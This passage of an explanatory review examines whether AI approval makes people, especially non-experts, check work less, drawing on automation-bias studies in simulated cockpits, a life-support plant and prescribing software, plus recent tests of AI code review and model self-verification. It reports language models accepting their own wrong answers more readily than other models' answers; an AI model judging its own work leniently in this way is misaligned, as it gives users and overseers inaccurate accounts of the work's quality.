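# Does AI approval make non-experts less likely to check for themselves?

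## What counts as approval and as independent checking

People now use AI systems to judge work as well as to produce it. Someone who cannot program can have a chatbot write the login page for a small website, ask it whether the page is secure, and be told that it is. They can then put the page online or first look for evidence of their own. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, studied pilots facing the same choice long before chatbots existed, and they use the terms automation bias and complacency for the ways it can go wrong. It is still unclear whether a machine's approval makes people check less, and whether the effect is strongest in people who lack the knowledge to judge the work.

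The chatbot's approval may well be wrong. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had seven language models write code for 100 authentication tasks, such as storing passwords and managing sessions, and found a flaw in 44% of the results. They founded the company behind the tool they used to count the flaws. They also left out the strongest models of the time, so the rate for the best current models may be lower.

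### Verdicts, recommendations and silence

Approval means any signal from an automated system that something is right or safe. The clearest form is an explicit verdict, such as a chatbot answering "yes" or a label marking a scan as normal. A recommendation to accept work also counts because it implies the work is correct, as when a coding assistant suggests merging a change.

The absence of a warning can also count as approval, though it is easier to overlook. If a prescribing system normally warns of dangerous drug combinations and shows no warning, the doctor has some reason to think the prescription is safe. This applies only when the person expects a warning, so the lack of one in a word processor is no reason to think a drug dose is safe. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants missed more prescribing errors when the alerts failed to appear than when they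 had no alert system, which is evidence that a missing warning can mislead.

AI code review also produces this kind of silence. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 265 real code changes from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, each containing a known security flaw. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin, running the model GPT-5.6 sol, returned no findings on 72 of them, or 27%. A developer who took an empty report as a pass would have received a wrong approval (approval of something faulty) in all 72 cases.

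### Why a second answer from the same model is not independent

Independent verification, or checking for short, means testing the work against evidence that does not come from the system that approved it. The owner of the login page could run a security scanner, try to get in without a password, or pay a programmer to read the code. An independent check can still be poor. Blain and Noiseux ran six standard security tools on AI-written code, and together the tools missed 88 of 90 flaws that the pair had proved mathematically.

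Asking the chatbot again, even in a new conversation, does not count as independent checking. It can still be useful. When Blain and Noiseux gave 89 pieces of provably flawed code back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, the models found the flaw in 70. But the second answer relies on the same training as the first and has the same gaps, so a model may miss a fault in review that it missed while writing.

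In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, and on average the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Across the six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced it as when another model had, after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier answer, it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

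Larger models may do better, and models are not always lenient towards their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that models accepted program-verified corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a model that had not written the drafts. But even an impartial model may not provide an independent check, because it will still repeat a mistake if it lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

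A different model gives a better second opinion than the same model does, but its errors partly overlap with the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Some of Song's records are incomplete, and the second model may have helped because it was more capable rather than because it was different. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, 23 of the 265 flaws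 were missed by all eight models, far more than expected if the models' errors were independent.

### Automation bias and complacency

An aid is an automated system that advises a person who makes the final decision. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithms in hiring, quotes the definition of automation bias by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues: the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". Under this definition, a person shows automation bias when they use the aid's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it themselves.

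The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. If the owner publishes the insecure login page because the chatbot called it secure, that is a commission error. If the owner publishes the same page because a scanner listed no problems, that is an omission error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A person can therefore check the evidence and still be misled by the AI's approval, if they see a warning sign but explain it away because the AI approved.

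Complacency means checking an automated system less than some stated standard requires. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, they do so less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, and find that both occur in experts as well as beginners.

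Researchers disagree about how often a person should monitor automation. Some infer complacency only when the person has missed a failure, which Merritt and colleagues call somewhat circular because it builds the outcome into the definition. Others compare the person's monitoring with an optimal rate, which first has to be worked out. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. Under other models of the penalties, reliability determines the best pattern, so whether a pilot counts as complacent can depend on the model used.

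### Why an error rate cannot show that checking fell

Many experiments record only whether people got the answer right, which doesn't show how much they checked. Suppose a person checks a share *q* of the outputs (the checking rate), and each check finds an existing fault with probability *d* (the detection rate). If the checks are the only safeguard, a fault slips through with probability 1 − *q* × *d*. An expert who checks a quarter of the items and catches 80% of the faults in them lets 80% of all faults through, the same share as a novice who checks every item and catches 20% of the faults.

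A rise in errors after an approval is also ambiguous. People may have stopped checking, or they may have checked as often as before but given less weight to what they found. Researchers can distinguish these only with a record of the checking, such as eye movements, opened files, tests run or sources consulted. Some studies have such records. For example, Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking work in which operators who missed automation failures had also looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process.

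### When less checking is reasonable

Checks cost time, money or effort, and most of them find nothing. Let *p* be the chance that an item is faulty, *L* the loss if the fault goes through, and *c* the cost of a check. On average a check saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) uses the same condition, that verification should reduce the expected loss by more than it costs. It describes automation bias as skipping verification regardless of whether that condition is met.

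Approval changes *p*. If 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, and an AI approves 95% of the sound items and 26% of the faulty ones, it approves 855 sound items and 26 faulty ones, so about 3% of the 881 approved items are faulty. Suppose also that a fault causes a loss of 600 and a check takes 10, in any common unit. An expert who checks a faulty item finds the fault 80% of the time, and a novice 20%.

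| Situation | Chance of a fault | Expert's expected saving from a check | Novice's expected saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 10% | 48 | 12 |
| Approved by the AI in the example | about 3% | about 14 | about 4 |
| Approved by a more lenient AI | about 8% | about 38 | just under 10 |

At a cost of 10, the expert should check both before and after the approval, and the novice only before it. A check is worthwhile for the expert when the chance of a fault exceeds about 2%, and for the novice when it exceeds about 8%. The approval lowers that chance to somewhere between the two thresholds. We would therefore expect non-experts to cut their checking more than experts do even if everyone reasoned well.

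The example's numbers are invented but plausible. The four best AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested missed 22% to 26% of the flaws, though they seldom gave a clean approval when they did, because they usually reported some other problem in the right file. The assumption that the AI approves 95% of sound items is generous for security work. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that leading models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of sound functions. At 46%, the AI would approve only 54% of sound items, which would raise the risk among approved items to about 5% and the novice's saving to about 6, still less than the cost.

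Lenience towards faulty work makes more difference. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on students' programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The last row of the table assumes an AI that approves 96% of sound items and 75% of faulty ones. Its approval is such weak evidence that checking and not checking are almost equally good choices for the novice, and if the AI were slightly more lenient, checking would be worthwhile again.

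The rule is also a simplification. It holds *d* fixed, but the faults that survive an AI's review may be the ones that are hard to find. If the expert in the example found fewer than about 56% of the surviving faults, checking approved items would no longer be worthwhile for the expert either. Checking can also be partial. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models early checks as catching the obvious errors and deeper ones as taking more and more effort. In that model, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly switch the best policy from verifying to not verifying. The cost *c* also grows when one reviewer faces a long queue of approved items, because checking one leaves less time for the others.

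Much of the damage from an insecure login page falls on the customers whose accounts it exposes, so an owner who counts only their own loss will check too little. The novice could also pay for a better check, an option the example leaves out. After the approval, a review by someone who catches 80% of faults is still worth about 14.

A fall in checking is therefore a bias only when people skip checks that are worth doing, for instance because they overestimate how much approval reduces the risk. Suppose the expert believed that approval cut the risk to 0.5% when the true figure was 3%. The expert would expect a check to save about 2 when it would really save about 14, and would wrongly skip it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a formal model of how people check AI verdicts, makes checking depend on *perceived* reliability. In that model, people also check less when checking takes more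 effort, and more when they are confident that they can evaluate evidence. Non-experts who lack that confidence may check very little with or without AI approval.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A decisive experiment would start with a collection of work in which the researchers know every fault. They would randomly assign each item approval from an AI, approval from a human reviewer, or no approval. Both kinds of approval would use the same wording and be wrong equally often. Experts and non-experts would then decide which items to accept. They would be able to check the items for themselves, and software would log each check. The researchers would reward correct decisions and charge for checks, so that they could calculate which checks were worth making. They would also ask participants how likely they thought each item was to be faulty.

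The items without approval provide a baseline for how much each group checks. Other items have human approval because people may check less when anyone else has approved the work, in which case the effect has little to do with AI. The logs can be used to distinguish people who did not look from those who looked and missed the fault.

Even this design has a weakness, because researchers can't assign expertise at random, and experts differ from non-experts in confidence, pay and habits as well as knowledge. A non-expert here is someone who lacks the domain knowledge to judge the output reliably. Researchers draw that line in different places, so a junior doctor may count as a novice in one study and an expert in another.

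Whether approval reduces checking *more* in non-experts also depends on how the reduction is measured. If approval cut experts' checking from 80% of items to 60%, and non-experts' from 20% to 10%, experts would have dropped by more percentage points (20 against 10) but non-experts by a larger proportion (half against a quarter). A study needs to report the starting rates so that readers can tell which it found.

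Simpler experiments can answer parts of the question. An experiment that compares right with wrong approvals, but has no group without approval, can show that people follow bad advice but not that approval made them check less. If an experiment tests only novices, it can show that they checked less, but not whether experts would have done the same.

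## Simulated cockpits and a simulated life-support plant

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Both groups had the same reliable instruments. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. They concentrated mostly on using a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for the aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and to watch a set of gauges. When a gauge moved into its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the matching button.

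Half of the students also had an automated aid, which reported these events in a corner of the screen and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events in the eight flights correctly, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

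Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events on which it was silent, while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of these, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The 41% is better evidence about checking than the 65% because it has a baseline. Seeing that a gauge is in the red takes no expertise, and students without an aid almost always noticed it. The students with an aid were therefore probably looking at the gauges less, though nobody recorded where they looked. The 65% has no baseline because students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow. Some students may also have glanced at the gauges and followed the aid anyway.

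Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Too much faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain the errors. At the end, the students estimated that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions had been right, but the true figure was 94% for both. They may have stopped watching the gauges because they no longer saw it as their job, even though they doubted that the aid did it well.

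Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. They responded correctly to about 11 more events when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. This aid was wrong on 12% of events. If people behaved the same way with a worse one, the advantage would disappear at an error rate of about 20%. They might well check more if the aid failed that often, which would raise that threshold. The students with the aid did not track the circle significantly better, so there is no sign that they used the attention they saved for flying.

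### Professional pilots and two-person crews

Professional pilots make similar errors. The trade publication Aviation Today describes simulated flights with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

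The pilots knew what to check and why, so ignorance cannot have been the cause. But every pilot received the false message, so the trial has no baseline either. Aviation Today also mentions an experiment by other researchers with a baseline. In that experiment, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's state.

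*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on an aid for pilots dealing with ice in flight. One version of the aid showed pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. With either version, pilots made more correct decisions when the information was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, mostly because they followed it even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. The harm was greater with the version that recommended an action.

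Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether holding pilots accountable for their performance would make them more careful in cockpits with computerised displays. It had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable of their own accord were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers made it after the fact and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel responsible. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues they would have expected but that had not been there, so asking people what they checked is a poor substitute for recording it.

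Pairs did no better than people working alone when Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator either solo or in twos. The pilot in each pair did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across solo and paired crews, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six each.

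That result could easily depend on the set-up. The co-pilots had sums to do, and the 96 crews were split among several kinds of training and display, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Skitka reports that a companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training can still reduce it usefully. In the experiment with pairs, students who had learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (more than two in five), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

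### A plant that records each check

The student flight experiments did not record what anyone looked at. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology solved this problem with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that hides the evidence until somebody clicks on it. The system runs by itself and keeps the oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits until a part fails.

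When a fault occurs in the simulated life-support plant, a red alarm comes on, a clock starts, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. Participants can compare the diagnosis with the plant's own readings, including tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each reading appears only when they click on it and disappears after ten seconds. Participants then choose a repair order from a menu or, with the most automated version of the aid, confirm the diagnosis and let the aid do the rest.

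A repair takes 60 seconds, during which someone has to keep the failing subsystem within its limits. The alarm turns green if the repair order was right. If the order was wrong, the alarm stays red and the participant has to control the plant by hand until a correct repair is complete. Participants also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. These side tasks matter because, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

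To calculate a checking rate from clicks, the researchers first worked out which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. Confirming a simple fault takes two readings, and a harder one takes three or four. The hardest faults take two readings and two test actions, in which the participant intervenes in the plant to tell two possible faults apart. The checking rate is the share of these steps that a participant completes between the alarm and the first repair order, so opening three of four necessary readings gives a rate of 75% for that fault.

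Some of the experiments instead count all *relevant* readings, a longer list that includes helpful but unnecessary ones. A rate of 60% on the longer list may reflect more thorough checking than it seems to. Neither rate shows how much the aid reduced checking, because the comparison was with the researchers' own standard, not with people who had no aid.

The participants were engineering students who had never used the simulation, but they do not count as non-experts because they could judge the aid's output. Before they met a wrong diagnosis, they had spent hours learning to diagnose the faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail. In the largest comparison of aids, participants working by hand in the first block identified between 81% and 87% of faults at the first attempt, depending on the group.

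### Missed alarms and a wrong diagnosis

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing a failure has more effect than hearing that one is possible. They told all participants that the aid could fail. For half of them, the alarm also failed to go off for two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers gave feedback to make sure these participants noticed. The other half trained with an aid that worked every time. Everyone then ran the plant for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. The analysis covers 23 people.

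At the first missed alarm, 80% of those who had only heard about failures (about eight out of ten people) made an omission error, meaning they did not react before the plant reached an extremely critical state. Among those who had experienced missed alarms, 18% (about two out of 11) made this error. The groups were tiny, but the gap is large.

The people who had experienced failures also clicked on more readings. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when no alarm was showing, they opened 19.1 readings a minute and the others opened 14.4. This is direct evidence about silence as a form of approval, because both groups saw the same quiet screen and the group with less reason to doubt it checked less.

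The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm. The error rate fell to 22% in the group that had only heard about failures and stayed at 18% in the other group. Experiencing one missed alarm during the test seems to have helped the first group as much as experiencing two in training had helped the second.

None of this carried over to the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with hardly any difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own with the opposite pattern, in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more closely but did not check more while the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A user who has seen a security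 scanner miss a flaw may then search more carefully when it reports nothing, but still accept its explanation of a flaw it does report.

Checking and errors were closely linked in this experiment. Over the first nine faults, participants who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, while those who later followed it opened 49%. When the wrong diagnosis came, about 80% of those who followed it had not completed the check. The other 20% or so had opened all the readings needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

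### Errors after a complete check

Four years later, Manzey and colleagues included a group with no aid. They randomly assigned 56 students to four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand, and each of the other three had a different aid. The first aid displayed only a diagnosis, the second also listed the steps to take, and the third carried out the whole repair once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. After a first block by hand, the aided groups worked with their aid for two hours. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

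Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people without one identified the same fault correctly. The type of aid made no significant difference to how many people followed the wrong diagnosis. Loss of skill doesn't explain the gap, because when the researchers took the aids away for a final block, participants diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster.

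The result is surprising because people had checked so much. The aided groups completed 93.5% of the necessary steps on average, and this figure did not fall during the two hours. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible way to save effort. Checking fell slightly as it took more work, from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 93.1% for the middle group and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the people whose aid carried out repairs checked the least. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the test actions.

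People with that aid also spent less time checking than people whose aid gave only a diagnosis. One reason may be that confirming quickly started the repair sooner. In an earlier experiment on nearly the same task, by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), the most automated aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so participants using it could not speed up the repair by approving early. They spent more time cross-checking than people with a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues caution that practice effects make that experiment hard to interpret, but the pattern fits the idea that people check less when checking delays the repair.

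Only seven of the 18 errors involved incomplete checks. The other 11 people had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. In the formula 1 − *q* × *d*, these people checked but failed at detection. Even if all 24 people who rejected the diagnosis had checked completely, only 24 of 35 complete checks, or 69%, would have led people to reject it. People given no diagnosis identified the fault correctly 93% of the time, although there were only 14 of them. A rule requiring everyone to open every reading would probably not have prevented many of the errors.

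The people who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if they had noticed that something did not fit. The people who followed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that this second group had looked at the readings without taking them in. They may instead have seen the contradiction and decided to believe the aid.

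People still identified more faults overall with the aid than without it. On the 18 ordinary faults, people with an aid were right almost every time and people without one about 91% of the time, a gain of roughly 1.6 faults per person. On the misdiagnosed fault, people with an aid did worse, by about 0.36 of a fault per person. The aid would do more harm than good only if a mistake on the misdiagnosed fault were at least four or five times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one. That is quite possible in a spacecraft or a hospital, but in the experiment all faults had much the same consequences.

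### Looking without noticing

To find out what people had taken in, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom used the aid that carried out repairs. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped, and the researchers asked which readings the person had opened and what the critical ones had shown. They had told everyone to expect five blocks of work so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

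Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Comparing the click records with the answers divides them into three groups:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and followed the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

Three of the four people in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right. It had actually been much lower than normal. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the records showed that he had opened both. By contrast, only four of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked. The one person who knowingly went against the evidence gave no clear reason.

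Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The evidence for it is suggestive, but it comes from the memories of four people. Some of them may have read the nitrogen flow correctly and misremembered it a moment later, because an automated message can also distort memory, as the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared show. Asking the questions immediately makes that less likely, and the reading times in the first experiment support the explanation that they did not take the value in. Manzey and colleagues also mention a simulator study by Sarter and colleagues (2007), in which pilots looked at the display showing their autopilot system's mode and still got the mode wrong.

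The effect makes checking harder to measure automatically. A log of opened files or viewed readings gives an upper limit on how much a person has checked, because someone can open a file and take nothing in. For the same reason, the flight students who missed gauge events may have looked at the gauges more often than their errors suggest.

However, participants seem to have rarely overruled the evidence knowingly in this task. People need a reason to trust the aid over evidence that contradicts it, and participants had little reason to doubt the readings. Discounting could be far more common when the evidence is uncertain, such as a blurred scan or a confusing error message.

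### The effect of an early failure

The second experiment also varied what its 88 participants experienced before the final wrong diagnosis. Half received another wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, 22 people then received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the other 22 people received 20 correct ones.

Among the people who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checks, against 92.0% for those without, so they skipped about a third as many. Across all 88 people, an early failure cut the number who followed the final wrong diagnosis from nine out of 44 to two out of 44.

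It is tempting to conclude that the extra checking prevented the errors. But the checking rates come only from the longer sessions, and in those sessions the early failure made almost no difference to the errors:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Errors without an early failure | Errors with an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the reduction came from the shorter sessions, for which Manzey and colleagues do not report checking rates. The protection may wear off as correct diagnoses accumulate, or the difference between the rows may be chance; the numbers are too small to tell. The experiment does show that an early failure raised checking and, with both session lengths combined, reduced errors.

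The results in the table also count against the idea that a long run of good advice makes people careless. The researchers had expected more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but found no significant difference. However, 20 diagnoses take about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues note that such effects normally develop over months or years of work with a system.

In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference report on the same participants, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that trust, measured on a ten-point scale, dropped sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly over the next 20 faults. The people who had seen the aid fail kept checking nearly everything even after they had come to trust it again. A survey of how much users trust a system may therefore be a poor guide to how much they check it.

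### Why the error rates vary so much

The share of people who followed the first wrong diagnosis ranged from 14% to 74% in these experiments:

| Experiment | People with an aid | Correct diagnoses beforehand | Checking rate | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 11 | 60% of relevant readings | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 93.5% of necessary steps | 43% |
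| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, short session | 22 | 5 | not reported | 27% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, long session | 22 | 20 | 92.0% of necessary steps | 14% |

The last two rows, which include only people who had not seen an early failure, give a combined rate of 20%. Chance accounts for some of the spread, since each person contributes a single right or wrong decision. A result of 74% from 23 people is compatible with a true rate of about 54% to 87%, and a result of 20% from 44 people with about 11% to 35%. These ranges do not overlap, so something else must have differed between the experiments.

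Training is one possible explanation. Reichenbach and colleagues gave participants about four hours of practice, then a 45-minute test the next day, and only those who passed took part in the experiment. Bahner and colleagues fitted practice in manual diagnosis into a single session and don't describe a similar test. Better-trained people may check more, or understand more of what they see. The particular wrong diagnosis could also matter, because each figure is based on one fault at the end of a session, and some faults may be easier to confuse than others. The experiments differed in too many ways to separate these explanations, so none of the percentages is a general estimate of how often people follow a wrong approval.

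The aid in these experiments also supplied the diagnosis before participants had formed their own view, then prompted them to accept it. Someone who asks an AI whether a login page they wrote is secure already has an answer in mind and possibly a stake in it, so the AI's verdict may affect them differently.

No experiment here gave experts and non-experts the same task with the same aid. The pilots and the students flew different simulators and faced different errors, so we can't conclude that pilots are more gullible because virtually all of them shut down an engine while students followed 65% of wrong instructions. Manzey and colleagues cite one finding that favours experts, from a study of pilots by Schriver and colleagues (2008). Experts paid more attention to the relevant cues when something had failed, and more attention was associated with more accurate decisions. If that also holds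 when an aid has wrongly approved something, experts should check more effectively than non-experts, even if approval makes both groups check less often. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in both groups, but it could be much stronger in one of them.

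## Prescribing and diagnosis with decision support

The Berlin researchers logged which readings people opened in the simulated plant, but they judged those logs against their own standard. An experiment with prescribing software allows a better comparison because it logged how often the same people checked with and without an aid. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) counted how often medical students looked drugs up in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. They used data from the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier paper that covered only the errors.

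The 120 students were in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities, and just over half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair. In each scenario, a student read a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to enter into a simulated prescribing system. One drug on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the student was supposed to leave it out. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

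Students could open the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, from inside the system. The researchers had made sure its entries gave enough information to spot the errors. The software logged each entry a student opened, and opening one counts as an independent check.

Each student completed scenarios under three conditions. In some scenarios, the alert system correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In others, it missed that drug and falsely warned about a safe one. In the rest, it was off, and the students knew this. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check with the drug reference.

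### Look-ups with and without alerts

Each row of this table covers 240 scenarios:

| Alert system | Looked up the dangerous drug | Missed the error | Missed it after looking the drug up | Missed it without looking the drug up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 47.1% | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct warning | 44.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Silent about the dangerous drug, false warning about a safe one | 15.4% | 77.1% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

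With the alert system off, students looked up the dangerous drug in nearly half of the scenarios. When the system was on but gave no alert for that drug, they looked it up a third as often. When it correctly warned them about a drug, they looked it up about as often as with the system off. The flight experiments also had a baseline, but they did not record checking.

However, whenever the system missed the real error, it also gave a false warning about another drug, which students looked up 48.9% of the time. Since each list contained one error, some students may have assumed that the flagged drug was the error and stopped searching. The experiment therefore cannot show how much checking would have fallen if the system had given no warnings.

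Students' reading times suggest that they spent part of their effort on the wrong drug. In scenarios where they opened at least one entry, reading took up an estimated 34% of their time with the system off, 26.6% with misleading alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Misleading alerts cut the share of time spent reading by about a fifth, but cut look-ups of the dangerous drug by two-thirds. Correct alerts cut the reading share by almost half, but reading less about the unflagged drugs did no harm because the system was right not to flag them.

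The baseline may also be a little high. When the alert system was off, the researchers told students so and advised them to use the reference, which may have prompted some look-ups. On the other hand, the low stakes may have reduced checking, since the patients were fictional and the students received two cinema vouchers for taking part. In the scenarios that Lyell and colleagues analysed, 11 students never opened an entry, while 34 opened at least one in every scenario. A doctor with a real patient might check more than these students did, or less if the ward was busy.

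### Why students missed the errors

When the system was silent, students who had not looked up the dangerous drug missed the error 82.8% of the time, compared with 45.9% for those who had. With the system off, students who had not looked it up also clearly missed the error more often on lists of eight drugs, but on lists of three the difference could have been due to chance.

Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that the missing look-ups caused errors. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the alerts affected look-ups, because the researchers controlled the alerts but the students chose what to look up. A student who already suspected a drug may have opened its entry to confirm the suspicion, and would have been more likely to catch the error even without looking it up.

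Even if the whole difference was causal, it explains less than half of the increase in missed errors. If students in the silent scenarios had looked up the dangerous drug as often as they did with the system off, and had otherwise done no better, they would have missed about 65% of the errors instead of 77%. They missed 47% with the system off, so about 18 of the 30 extra percentage points would remain.

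Students may also have drawn less on what they already knew. With the system off, they caught 54 errors without opening the drug's entry. In the silent scenarios they caught only 35 that way, even though they left the entry unopened far more often. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them, as one would expect if they were thinking less about each drug.

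*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person follows the aid without consulting evidence that is easy to reach, from strong automation bias, in which the person follows the aid despite knowing of contrary evidence. Students missed 185 errors when the system was silent, and in 168 of those cases they had not looked anything up. At most, the other 17 could be cases of strong bias, but some of those students had probably opened the entry and overlooked the relevant line.

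This is nearly the reverse of the plant experiment that included an unaided group, where most participants who made errors had checked completely. Those participants knew which readings mattered for each diagnosis. The students had up to eight drugs to look up and, when the system gave no alert, no indication of which to look up first.

Correct alerts still helped. Across the full experiment, including scenarios in which the researchers interrupted the students, students made 320 prescribing errors of all kinds with no alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with misleading ones. If students always behaved the same way and every error mattered equally, the alerts would do more harm than good only if they misled in over 40% of scenarios. Real alert systems may fail less often than that, but a hospital that counted only total errors could miss that the remaining errors are concentrated where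 the system is silent.

### Silence and the "normal" verdict

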